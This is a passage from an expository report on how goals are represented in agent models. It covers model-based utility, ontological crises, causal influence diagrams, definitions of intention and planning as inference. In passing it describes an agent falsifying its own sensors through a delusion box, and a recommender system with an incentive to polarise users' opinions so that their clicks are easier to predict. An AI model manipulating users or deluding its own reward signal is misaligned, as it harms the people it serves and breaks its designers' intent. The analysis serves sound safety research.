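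A utility function can also take in the agent's whole history, its actions as well as its observations. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalises AIXI in this way. Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing output, so the utility function needs a rule for histories that end early. In the paper's example, an agent has two buttons. The safe button gives a reward of 1 at every step. The risky one gives 2, but each press has an even chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. If the first step has a weight of 1/2 and each later step has half the weight of the one before, always pressing the safe button is worth 1 and always pressing the risky one is worth 2/3. But if the utility function added a bonus of more than 1/3 for a history that ends, the agent should choose the risky button. An early ending can be read as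 the agent's death, or only as ignorance about what comes next, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for the first reading.

### Scoring the model instead of the senses

People can usually avoid deluding themselves, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) draws on how they do it. Hibbard cares about the happiness of dogs that are out of sight. Hearing nothing, Hibbard concludes that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. Hibbard bases this judgement on a mental model built from observations, rather than on any present observation. A film on television wouldn't change it, because Hibbard knows films are make-believe.

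A model-based utility function copies this arrangement. During a training period, the agent explores and looks for the program *q* that best explains its history *h* of actions and observations:

$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Here *P*(*h* | *q*) is the probability that the program would produce this history, and *ρ*(*q*) favours short programs, as AIXI's weights do. Unlike AIXI, the agent keeps only the winning program, *q*₀. It then matches a specification from its designers to some part of that program. The specification might be a name, an address and some photographs of a man called John Smith, plus a description of good health. Finally, it scores its history using the model's hidden states:

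$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

Each *z* is one way the hidden states might have developed, given what the agent has seen and done. If the utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, the sum is the probability that he is healthy.

Hibbard works through a toy world with three hidden true-or-false variables, *s*, *r* and *v*. At every step, *r* takes the previous value of *s*, and *v* takes the previous value of *r*. *s* becomes true if exactly one of *r* and *v* was true at the previous step, and false otherwise, except that 1% of the time it takes the opposite value. The agent has sensors for *s* and *v* but not for *r*. It also has a delusion box, a switch that lets the agent replace both sensor readings with values it chooses. Its goal is to set a dial to match "the environment variable that is not observed".

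Nobody tells the agent that *r* exists. During training, however, the readings usually cycle through a seven-step pattern, and two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to track all seven steps. The shortest adequate program therefore contains a third variable, which the specification selects.

As long as the agent watches *s*, it knows *r* for certain, because *r* is always the last value of *s*. If it uses the switch to falsify its readings, it has to calculate *r* from old data while random flips accumulate. Within a few steps its guesses are right only about 98% of the time, and their accuracy keeps falling toward chance. So it leaves the switch off. Favorable false readings would not raise its score either, because its history includes the fact that it threw the switch, and its model takes that into account when interpreting the readings.

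Hibbard gives two examples of this kind but does not prove the result for a broad class of agents. The incentive to keep observing also depends on the world being partly random. In a deterministic world, an agent that had learned an accurate model could predict everything without observing, so it would have no reason to protect its sensors or to falsify them.

The repair requires designers to write the goal before they know what the model will contain. The specification might match nothing in the model, or several things. Hibbard accepts that the agent would then fail or keep learning to try to find a match, and that the method cannot work in a completely unknown environment. The model also has to be accurate. Hibbard replies in the note *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. He gives the example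 of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and could shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair.

Even an accurate model may be hard to use for specifying a goal. The article *ontology identification* describes a hypothetical agent with unlimited computing power that tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, meaning carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs, and there is no general rule for finding diamonds inside an arbitrary program, even one that predicts everything the agent sees, although the goal itself seems clear. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a version of the same article, calls this the problem of unknown representation. If a designer asked AIXI for pictures of diamonds instead, the designer would get only pictures. It might help to restrict the hypotheses to causal models, as Hibbard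 does in the examples, so that the goal could refer to whatever *causes* pictures of diamonds. That would still fail if the most natural causal model described a computer running some other program.

### Caring about ghosts

Human goals raise the same difficulty, and we can't redesign a person's model of the world. John Wentworth describes the problem in *The Pointers Problem*. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank those worlds. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but does not notice a genocide that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported. But the person wanted the killing not to happen, whether or not they ever heard of it.

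An obvious correction is to tell the AI to satisfy people's values in reality, not just in their opinion, but this is hard to apply when they value something that doesn't exist. Suppose someone wants ghosts to be happy, and would not settle for an illusion that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what the AI should do for that person.

Wentworth argues that a person's utility function takes latent variables as its inputs, meaning variables in the person's world model that the person does not observe directly. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are all latent variables. Some, such as the happiness of a stranger on another continent, are things the person will never observe or think about. The person can still make decisions easily, because choosing between two options requires only the difference between them, and the stranger's happiness is usually the same in both. But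 this makes it hard for anyone else to learn the person's values by watching those decisions.

An AI that wants to help a person also has to choose which model of the world to use. If it uses the person's model, it will inherit the person's mistakes. If it uses a better model of its own, the things the person cares about may not appear in it. Suppose people want to cure depression, which they think of as a single hidden cause of many symptoms. An AI might have a more accurate model with no such cause, only sleeplessness, low mood and fatigue, each making the others worse. It would know more than they do about how to help, but its model would contain nothing called depression to reduce. It would be a mistake either to convince everyone that depression had been cured or to go back to the cruder model.

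The pointers problem is to find what, if anything, a latent variable corresponds to in the world or in another model. Sometimes the answer is clear. For example, Wentworth expects that even an alien with a very different model could recognise trees, because examining one tree tells you about others.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when such a translation is guaranteed. Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two observables but may explain them with different latent variables, each of which accounts for the whole statistical connection between the observables. Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if each observable alone determines hers. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets this condition, at least approximately, because it can be measured from any large enough part of the gas. The bias of a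 coin doesn't meet it if the observables are single tosses, because one toss gives little information about the bias.

The condition is necessary because Bob could use either observable as his latent variable, so Alice's variable is safe only if it is a function of each. The theorem holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. But it assumes that both parties already predict the observables equally well, whereas people would hope for an AI that predicts better than they do. It also gives no guarantee for a variable that leaves a trace in only one place, or for something that doesn't exist, such as a ghost.

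### Carrying a goal into a new model

An agent can face the same problem on its own when learning changes its ontology, the set of things and quantities its model uses to describe the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because the goal may have no clear meaning in the new model and the agent cannot plan until it finds one.

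De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action *x*, a matrix *T*ˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a matrix *A* gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The aim is to find a translation *φ* that turns each new state into a set of probabilities over old states. If *U* is the old utility function, the new one is *U* ∘ *φ*, so a new state is worth the average of the old states it translates into. A second translation, *φ*⁻¹, goes from old to new, although it need not be an exact inverse. The two should make this total as small as possible:

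$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1})$$

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, added up over all the starting states. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra translation in each of the terms with *A*, which does not fit the sizes of the matrices or the accompanying explanation.) The first term compares the new model's direct prediction of what an action does with the prediction obtained by translating the state into the old model, taking the action there and translating the result back. The second term compares the two models' predictions of sensor readings, and the other two terms repeat these comparisons in the opposite direction.

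As an example, de Blanc takes an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the old utilities are (0, 0, 0, 1). Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, a computer search found this translation, counting squares from the left:

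| New square | What it translates into |
|---|---|
| First (left end) | The old first square |
| Second | The old second square |
| Third (middle) | The old second square with a probability of 0.503, the old third with a probability of 0.496 |
| Fourth | The old third square |
| Fifth (right end) | The old fourth square |

The new end squares translate into the old end squares, and the new middle square is split almost evenly between the two old middle squares. If each new square gets the average utility of the old squares it translates into, the new utilities are (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent should still go to the right end, as one would hope.

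The fit is far from perfect, and no translation could make a corridor of four squares behave exactly like one of five. Suppose the agent moves right from the new middle square to the fourth square. In the old model, it starts in the second or third square with about equal probability, and moves to the third or fourth. The search's reverse translation maps the old fourth square to the new fifth, and the old third square to the new fourth with a probability of 0.715. The round trip therefore gives a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715, or about 36%, to the square where the agent ends up, and about 50% to the right end.

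This did no harm to a goal about the right end, but it can cause problems for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second square from the left, its old utilities would have been (0, 1, 0, 0), and the new ones would be (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0). The middle square is now worth about half as much as the second. That might be fair if the designer meant "in the middle of the corridor, but towards the left", but if the designer meant "next to the left end", the middle square should be worth nothing. Both descriptions picked out the same square in the old corridor, so the designer never had to choose between them. Even for the original goal, de Blanc allows that one might conceivably prefer the fourth square, since the corridor is longer than the agent had thought.

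Several translations can also fit equally well. De Blanc's search found several local optima, solutions that no small change would improve. Worse, the criterion depends only on what actions do and what sensors show. For example, both models might contain a coin in a sealed box, which the agent can neither see nor touch but wants to be heads up. Swapping heads and tails in the translation changes no prediction, so a translation that reverses the agent's goal scores as well as one that preserves it. Wentworth considers it normal for people to value things they will never observe, and those values are the ones this method is most likely to lose.

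### Ways out of an ontological crisis

One response is never to change the ontology. The diamond article describes an agent that can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms. If it saw the results of quantum experiments, it would conclude that an enormous computer made of atoms was simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. It would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer. An agent that accepted that quantum universes were possible but gave them all equal utility would behave the same way, so the behaviour doesn't show whether the restriction is in the agent's beliefs or in its goal.

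Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a default rule for changing a utility function: when something valuable turns out to consist of something else, value that. For example, people might value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because "real" warmth does not exist, or they could reason that the moving particles *are* the warmth and go on preferring summer to winter. An agent that stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent as one that transferred its concern to the particles, so logic alone does not require the transfer. The argument for it is an appeal to people who have not yet settled the matter.

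The rule is easiest to apply when an old concept matches a single new one, as heat matches the motion of particles, but it is needed most when there is no such match. If people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and of fireplaces as one thing, they would have had to decide whether to keep valuing both once science showed that they were different. The diamond maximiser has a similar decision to make when it learns about neutrons. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as the common kind of carbon but has two more neutrons, and the old goal did not specify whether it counts. The article compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person once we know that minds have parts, some of which chimpanzees share with us. No formula for matching two models could settle such a question, because the answer is partly a new value judgement.

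Sometimes it is better to rescue what motivated a goal than the goal as written. If people believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that caloric was what made warmth good, they would gain little by looking for the most caloric-like substance in modern physics. Arbital suggests that they go back to the feeling that came before the theory and connect it to the particles that modern physics describes. People can do this because they still have the feeling. An artificial agent whose only goal is a utility function over caloric has nothing earlier to go back to, unless its designers gave it something, such as a record of why they chose the goal.

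Designers could also have the agent ask them when it is unsure. The agent then has to find its designers in the new model, and if its old model defined them as arrangements of atoms, it has to translate that definition too. Another option is to make the goal conditional on the ontology. Alice might value states of a three-dimensional world only on the condition that the world has three dimensions. If she discovered a fourth, she would know that her old utility function no longer applied, rather than conclude that everything had become infinitely valuable. This would protect her from a bad translation of her goal, but she would still need a good one. One could also write the goal as a small model of its own and look for its counterpart in each new model.

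Some researchers think the danger is exaggerated. People learned that they were made of atoms and carried on much as before. Someone who lights incense for ghosts and also protects their family will probably keep protecting their family after they stop believing in ghosts, because only a few of their values involved ghosts. The case is harder if they were also honest and hard-working because they wanted the approval of their ancestors' ghosts. They would surely find some way to go on, but they might not trust their first reaction and might want help thinking it through.

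One proposal for an AI giving that help is to let people's own standards decide which model best tracks the things they care about. Most people would trust an excellent psychiatrist to judge how depressed they are, even if the psychiatrist's theory of depression were completely different from theirs. Similarly, they could accept an AI's estimate of something in their own model without sharing the AI's model, if they had good reason to think the estimate depended on the truth and not just on their opinion of it.

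## Writing the goal into the model as a variable, a function or an operation

Suppose an observer has concluded that the resident of a house wants a warm room. This goal is about a state of the environment, but the observer still has to represent it in the model. Researchers who work with causal models may add a variable for the agent's utility or intention, write the goal as a function that scores the variables, or treat it as an operation that somebody performs on the model.

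Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, illustrate the problem with a heater. Their model has three variables: the weather, the heater and the room temperature. The room is warm if the weather is mild or the heater is on, and cold otherwise. In the model, the weather and the heater do not affect each other. Yet in the records the heater is on in cold weather and off in mild weather, and the room is always warm. The model does not explain this pattern, but the presence of a resident who wants a warm room would explain it.

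### A utility node

An influence diagram is a causal model with two special kinds of variable. A decision node stands for a choice the agent makes, and a utility node holds a number the agent tries to maximise. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) traces the idea to Howard and Matheson in 1984. Analysts traditionally drew these diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict the behaviour of a machine learning system trained to maximise something.

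In a causal influence diagram, every arrow stands for a causal influence, and following the arrows never leads back to the same node. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the value of that variable when it decides. Every other node has a rule for how it depends on the variables that point to it, but a decision node has no rule until the agent chooses a policy. The best policy has the highest expected total across the utility nodes.

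In the house, the heater is the decision. Say that a "comfort" node is worth 10 when the room is warm and 0 when it is cold, that a "bill" node is worth −3 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off, and that the weather is cold half the time. If the resident cannot tell what the weather is like, leaving the heater on is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and leaving it off is worth 5 on average, so she leaves it on. Now draw an arrow from the weather to the heater, which lets her look out of the window first. Her best policy is to switch the heater on only when it is cold. That is worth 8.5 on average, and it produces the pattern in the records. (The gain of 1.5 is what Everitt and colleagues call the value of information.)

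An arrow could not run from the room's temperature to the heater, because the temperature depends on the heater and the arrow would create a loop. Everitt and colleagues add information arrows only from variables that the decision does not affect.

With a utility node, one can learn something about an agent's incentives from the diagram before filling in any numbers. An agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path runs from its decision through that variable to its utility. For example, when a system recommends posts, the posts affect the user's opinions, and both affect how often the user clicks. Since a path runs through the opinions, the system may have a reason to change them, for instance by showing polarising posts that make the user's clicks easier to predict.

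One proposed fix was to reward the system for *predicted* clicks, calculated from a model of the user's original opinions. The path through the changed opinions then disappears from the diagram. But Kenton and colleagues point out that this diagram has two readings, because it shows which variables the goal depends on but not where the rule for the utility node came from. They give every ordinary variable a mechanism variable, which stands for the rule that governs it. For example, a cold day changes the weather variable, while a shift to a colder climate changes its mechanism. If engineers trained the click predictor on the behaviour of past users, then a change in how people react to posts will change the predictor. The predictor is the rule for the utility node, so the system's policy will change too. In that case the system is adapting to how its posts influence people, which the fix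 was supposed to prevent. Kenton and colleagues conclude that this kind of analysis is reliable only when nothing else in the model shapes the rules of the non-decision variables.

### A function over the other variables

Jørgensen and colleagues normally represent utility as a function outside the graph, which takes the values of the ordinary variables and returns a number. In the resident's case, the only variables are the weather, the heater and the room. The function assigns 10 to a warm room and 0 to a cold one, then subtracts 3 if the heater is on.

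Their reason is that outcomes *constitute* utility rather than cause it. When the room gets warm, nothing further has to happen for the resident to have what she wanted. They illustrate this with two agents who both care about how many bicycles there are in the world. One wants as many as possible and the other as few as possible. The first agent's utility node equals the number of bicycles, and the second's equals minus that number, so if the first is at 5, the second must be at −5. But causal modellers usually assume that each variable has its own independent mechanism, so that one can intervene on one variable without changing how the others work. That assumption fails here, because nobody could raise the first agent's utility to 6 while there are still five bicycles and the second agent's utility is still −5.

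The argument seems right for utility in this strict sense, and it could be made with a single agent. It has less force against many of the diagrams people draw, because their utility nodes often stand for events. In Kenton and colleagues' mouse example, the event is getting the cheese, which happens after the mouse reaches the square. Somebody could take the cheese away in between. A reward signal is also an event. Ring and Orseau's delusion box sets the reward to its maximum and leaves the rest of the world unchanged, which is the kind of intervention that makes no sense for the bicycles. A model of a system trained on rewards may therefore need both a variable for the signal and a function that specifies whether the agent cares about the signal or about what the signal was meant to indicate.

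Keeping the utility function separate also makes it easy to revise the assumed goal without changing the causal model. Two observers who disagree about what the resident wants can share one model and apply different utility functions to it. Jørgensen and colleagues call a variable's mechanism an agent, relative to a utility function, if it responds with a best policy for that function whatever the other mechanisms are. They call it a *non-trivial* agent if its behaviour also differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This second condition excludes a rock, but with a constant utility function, anything that changes its behaviour between settings would still qualify.

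### Intention with and without a variable

The most direct way to represent why the resident uses the heater is to add a variable for her intention. Compagno and Zennaro describe a version with an arrow from the room's temperature to the intention and another from the intention to the heater. It accounts for the records, but it has a loop, because the heater affects the temperature. They group this design with models that have decision and utility nodes, and cite *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) as an example.

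Ward and colleagues define intention by comparing policies in an influence diagram, without adding a variable for it. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent once the same outcome was guaranteed to follow from it. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the money were coming anyway, Bob would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car, even if he knows that he will.

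The full definition has to deal with chance and with mixed motives. Let π be the policy the agent follows and π̂ an alternative. The agent intends the outcomes of a set of variables *Y*, in a set of circumstances *W*, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\Big]$$

and if no smaller choice of *Y* and *W* would do. The left side is the expected total utility of the agent's policy. The right side is the expected total utility of the alternative, in a world where the variables in *Y* come out, in the circumstances *W*, as they would have under π.

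The resident who cannot see the weather leaves the heater on, which is worth 7, rather than off, which is worth 5. If the room were sure to be warm in cold weather regardless, leaving the heater off would be worth 10, so the condition holds. Guaranteeing a warm room in mild weather adds nothing, since it would be warm anyway. So she intends to warm the room when it is cold outside but not when it is mild, even though the heater runs in both cases. The bill is a side effect, because if she had to pay it with the heater off as well, leaving the heater off would be worth only 2 and she would still want it on.

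*Y* can contain several variables because people may act for several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Ward and colleagues imagine a donor who wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, and who would not donate for only one of these benefits. She intends all three, but she does not intend to receive the charity's newsletter, which is excluded because *Y* must be as small as possible.

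This definition needs the agent's beliefs as well as its utilities, so the diagram has to be the agent's world model. In a well-known philosophical case, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, but he is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The pedestrian and the uncle are one person in the observer's model but two in Louis's, and he did not intend to kill either of them with the car.

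Researchers can rarely read an AI system's beliefs and utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. It requires only a record of which policy the system adopts under each intervention, so the model needs no utility nodes. If fixing an outcome in advance makes the system change its policy, the system intended that outcome, again provided the set is as small as possible. They prove that the two definitions agree if the system picks a best policy under every intervention and changes policy only when the new one is strictly better.

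Ward and colleagues tried this on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model urged the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user an ambulance. That is a natural reading, although the extra sentence also changed the question. Ward and colleagues admit that a very broad range of systems can count as having intentions under this definition, since it applies to anything that adapts.

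### An operation that compares two worlds

Compagno and Zennaro think it is a mistake to make an intention one more cause among others. They leave the causal model of the house as it is and describe the resident as someone who acts *on* it. An ordinary intervention sets a variable to a fixed value, such as "heater on". Their *intentional intervention* sets it to a value that depends on what would otherwise have happened to some variable further down the line:

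$$do^\star(H^\star = f(T))$$

Here *T* is the temperature the room would have had without the agent, *f* is the agent's rule for responding to it, and *H*\* is what the heater actually does. If *f* returned "on" at every temperature, this would be an ordinary intervention.

To work out the result, one makes two copies of the model. Compagno and Zennaro call the pair a structural final model. In one copy, the agent sets the heater, and this copy produces the records. The other runs without the agent and is never observed. Both copies have the same background causes, so the weather is the same in both. In the usual model of a counterfactual, the observed world is the one without an intervention, and the imagined world is the one with it. Here, the observed world includes the agent's intervention and the imagined world leaves it out.

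In their simulation, the weather is cold half the time, and without an agent the heater comes on at random half the time. The agent's rule is to have the heater on if the room would otherwise be cold, and off if it would be warm. That gives four equally likely cases:

| Weather | Heater without the agent | Room without the agent | Heater with the agent | Room with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
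| Cold | Off | Cold | On | Warm |
| Cold | On | Warm | Off | Cold |
| Mild | Off | Warm | Off | Warm |
| Mild | On | Warm | Off | Warm |

Whether the heater is on is unrelated to the weather when there is no agent. When the agent is present, the heater is on half the time in cold weather and never in mild weather. A statistical test on 10,000 simulated cases detected the difference. So if the causal model is right and the heater is still correlated with the weather in the data, someone has probably been adjusting the heater.

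In the second row of the table, however, the heater would have come on by itself and warmed the room, so the agent's rule turns it off and the room ends up cold. Overall, the room is warm three times out of four, no more often than if the agent had not acted. This happens because the rule responds only to the temperature, regardless of whether the heater caused it. If the heater never comes on by itself, only the first and third rows can occur, and these match the original records.

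The method also depends on trusting the causal model. A heater wired to an outdoor thermometer would produce the same link between weather and heater with nobody at home, and an observer whose model left out the wire would wrongly infer that someone was there. The method can also miss an agent. One that set the heater at random would create no such link and would only change how often the heater was on, and one that always did what the heater would have done anyway would change nothing. Compagno and Zennaro accept that this kind of test can detect an intervention but cannot rule one out.

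Their second example is about identifying an agent's goal. Smoking causes both pleasure and lung damage. If removing the damage doesn't change how much people smoke, but removing the pleasure does, they smoke for the pleasure. This is close to the behavioural test of Ward and colleagues, who also fix an outcome and look for a change in behaviour. But the two methods can give different answers. In the simulation, the smoker smokes whenever the pleasure would otherwise be above a certain level, so would keep smoking if a high level of pleasure were guaranteed. On Ward and colleagues' definition, someone who keeps smoking when the pleasure is guaranteed anyway is not smoking to get it.

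The same operation describes the resident, who acts when what she wants would be missing, and the simulated smoker, who acts when it would be present. The operation identifies the variable that the agent responds to, but whether the agent wants more or less of it depends on how one reads *f*. In this report's terms, *f* is a policy that takes a prediction as its input, and an observer still has to infer the goal from that policy.

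The construction assumes that the agent knows the true causal structure and acts much faster than the background causes change. If the agent were too slow, the weather might turn mild before the heater had any effect, and the two copies would no longer share the same weather. The assumption about speed is reasonable for a heater, but the first assumption is more restrictive because it excludes the mistaken agents that make goals hard to infer, such as the mouse that had a cold and went to the wrong square. Compagno and Zennaro say that an agent who misjudged what would happen might turn on the heater unnecessarily, and they exclude that case. They do not require the agent to be rational, however, so *f* can represent arbitrarily foolish choices.

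### Seven requirements

Compagno and Zennaro score their method and three others on seven requirements. One of the three puts the agent into the background causes, for example by setting the heater's probability of being on equal to the frequency of bad weather. Another adds variables to the model, and the third adds time steps, so that an earlier temperature affects the present intention.

| Requirement | Background causes | Added variables | Time steps | Intentional intervention |
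|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is a causal model that holds without the agent, and different interventions can apply to it | No | No | No | Yes |
| It is explicit which state the agent is aware of | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is explicit which state the agent aims at | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model explains data that the agentless model cannot | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model separates intended effects from side effects | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
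| There are no causal loops | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The model works on data without a time dimension | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The method's inventors chose these requirements, so it is unsurprising that the method meets them all. The criticism of influence diagrams in the top row is fair. A decision node has no rule until an agent supplies one, so the diagram does not show what the heater would do in an empty house. One can add a default such as "stays off", but choosing one for a heater on a timer would take some thought. The "yes" for making the aim explicit is generous, since the operation leaves the aim inside *f*. The "no" for loops is wrong for some of the models in that column.

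### Do intention variables run backwards in time?

According to Compagno and Zennaro, a loop from an effect through an intention back to the action allows backward causation, and their diagram does have this problem. If this evening's temperature causes the intention, and the intention causes the heater to come on, then the resident turns on the heater because of a temperature that the heater has not yet produced.

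The arrow starts in the wrong place. The resident acts on the temperature she expects, and she has that expectation before she touches the heater. Arrows could run from the weather to her forecast, from the forecast to the heater and from the heater to the room without forming a loop. Compagno and Zennaro would presumably object that this makes the agent just another mechanism in the house, but that is a different objection, and it has little force for an embedded agent.

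The criticism doesn't apply to Ward and colleagues either. Their graphs are acyclic by definition, and intention has no arrows going in or out, because it is a property of the agent's policy.

In mechanised models, which include the mechanism variables, some arrows seem to point backwards in time. In Kenton and colleagues' example, a mouse on ice ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%. If the cheese is instead on the right only 10% of the time, these figures swap, and a mouse that is aware of the change will go left. So there is an arrow from the mechanism for getting the cheese to the mechanism for the mouse's choice, even though the mouse chooses before it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues compare this to Scott Garrabrant's description of agents as ways for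 the future to influence the past, through the agent's model of the future.

Kenton and colleagues suggest imagining that somebody puts the mouse on the ice again and again. Changing a mechanism means changing where the cheese tends to be in every trial, and the mouse adapts because of what happened in earlier trials. The arrow summarises that learning, so nothing travels back in time. If somebody moves the cheese in a single trial after the mouse has finished learning, they are intervening on an ordinary variable, and the mouse's policy stays the same.

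With one mouse, there is no loop even among the mechanisms, but loops can arise there when several agents adapt to each other. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two people each choose between the opera and a football match. Both would rather go together, but one prefers the opera and the other the football. Each person's policy depends on the other's, so the arrows between the two policies form a loop. The ordinary variables form no loop, because the choices lead to the payoffs and no arrows lead back. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) draws the same contrast between a game's ordinary graph, which has no cycles, and its mechanisms, which may have them. Kenton and colleagues build the contrast into their definition, which allows arrows from mechanisms to ordinary variables but not the other way, so a loop among policies cannot become a loop among events.

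This answers the objection about backward causation, but a cyclic model may have many solutions or none, as Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) note in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*. The opera game has three: both people go to the opera, both go to the football, or each picks their own favourite with a probability of two-thirds. The model does not predict which of these will happen.

Mechanised models also give up the assumption that mechanisms are independent, which Jørgensen and colleagues relied on in the bicycle case. They use mechanised models themselves, so they can hardly object to every dependence between mechanisms. The two cases differ because learning makes the mouse's policy depend on where the cheese tends to be, whereas no process makes the bicycle-hater's utility depend on a bicycle-lover's.

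### When the goal needs a variable of its own

A goal deserves its own variable when somebody is going to vary the goal. Jørgensen and colleagues follow this rule in spite of their argument about bicycles. They simulate countries whose citizens vote on how much to pollute, as part of a test of whether a whole country can count as one agent. Each citizen's utility is

$$U = aq - bq^2 - dQ^2$$

where *q* is the pollution from the citizen's own country, *Q* is the world's total, and *a*, *b* and *d* differ from person to person. The experimenters then change people's preferences by lowering *a*, as a tax or a campaign might. Suppose *b* and *d* are both 1 and the other countries emit 2 units between them. A citizen whose *a* falls from 12 to 8 will want their own country to emit 1 unit where they used to want 2. Because the experiment acts on preferences, Jørgensen and colleagues add an explicit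 utility node, with one entry for each citizen.

A tax changes the rule that connects outcomes to satisfaction, and it can do so for one citizen without changing the neighbours' rules. In a mechanised model, this is an intervention on the utility node's mechanism. The bicycle argument does not rule out such an intervention, because it shows only that nobody can change how satisfied an agent is while every outcome stays the same.

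If the goal stays fixed, a function can represent it with fewer variables than a utility node would need. For the resident of the house, a function is enough to predict when the heater will be on, and Ward and colleagues' comparison can then distinguish the warm room, which she intends, from the bill, which is a side effect. A utility node would become useful if she had a baby and began to care more about warmth, and we wanted to know how her use of the heater would change. The intentional intervention suits an observer who trusts their causal model but has some records that do not fit it, and who does not yet know whether anybody lives in the house.

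Taxes and campaigns are known ways to change what people prefer. An observer who draws a utility node for a trained neural network can easily change the goal in the diagram, but would still have to find out what change to the network, if any, corresponds to that edit.

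## Goals as predictions the agent makes true

A utility function scores outcomes, while another part of the model predicts them. Several research traditions instead represent a goal in the same form as a belief, as something the agent expects. In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit, who leads a complex systems research group, describes someone who predicts that they will be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds. Their hand is empty, so the prediction is wrong. They can correct the error by changing the prediction or by picking up the cup.

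### Assuming success

In planning as inference, the agent assumes that it succeeded and works out what it probably did. Sergey Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds a variable *O* to each step of a decision problem. It equals 1 if the step was "optimal", and its probability depends on the reward *r* for taking action *a* in state *s*:

$$p(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = \exp(r(s_t, a_t))$$

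Rewards have to be zero or negative here, since a probability cannot exceed 1. The agent then supposes that every step was optimal. The probability of a whole trajectory *τ*, meaning a series of states and actions, becomes

$$p(\tau \mid O_{1:T} = 1) \propto \Big[p(s_1)\prod_t p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\Big]\exp\Big(\sum_t r(s_t, a_t)\Big)$$

The square brackets contain the agent's ordinary beliefs about how the world responds to actions. The last factor gives more weight to trajectories with high rewards. The agent treats its own success as evidence, updates on it, and draws its next action from the resulting distribution, so it never searches for a maximum.

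This can go wrong even in a single choice. Suppose one action succeeds 90% of the time and another 30%, and the agent starts with equal odds of taking either. Out of 200 such agents, 100 take each action, and 90 and 30 of them succeed. The better action therefore accounts for 90 of the 120 successes:

$$P(\text{better} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75$$

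An agent that acts on this picks the worse action a quarter of the time. It has correctly worked out what successful agents tend to do, which is different from what is most likely to succeed.

*Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* (2021) would not count this as a failure, because it defines optimal behaviour as the whole distribution rather than the most probable behaviour in it. That definition may suit a description of people, who often pick the second-best option, but it would be a strange standard for a surgeon choosing between two operations.

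Taking the most probable action fixes this example only because the starting odds were equal. An agent that began four times as likely to take the worse action would still favour that action after conditioning on success, by 57% to 43%. Repeating the process is more reliable. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) retrain a predictor on its own successful actions, so that the result of one round becomes the starting odds of the next. In the example, each round triples the odds of the better action, so its probability rises from 75% to 90% and then to 96%. They prove that this converges on an optimal policy in any finite problem that ends in success or failure, provided the agent initially gives every action some chance.

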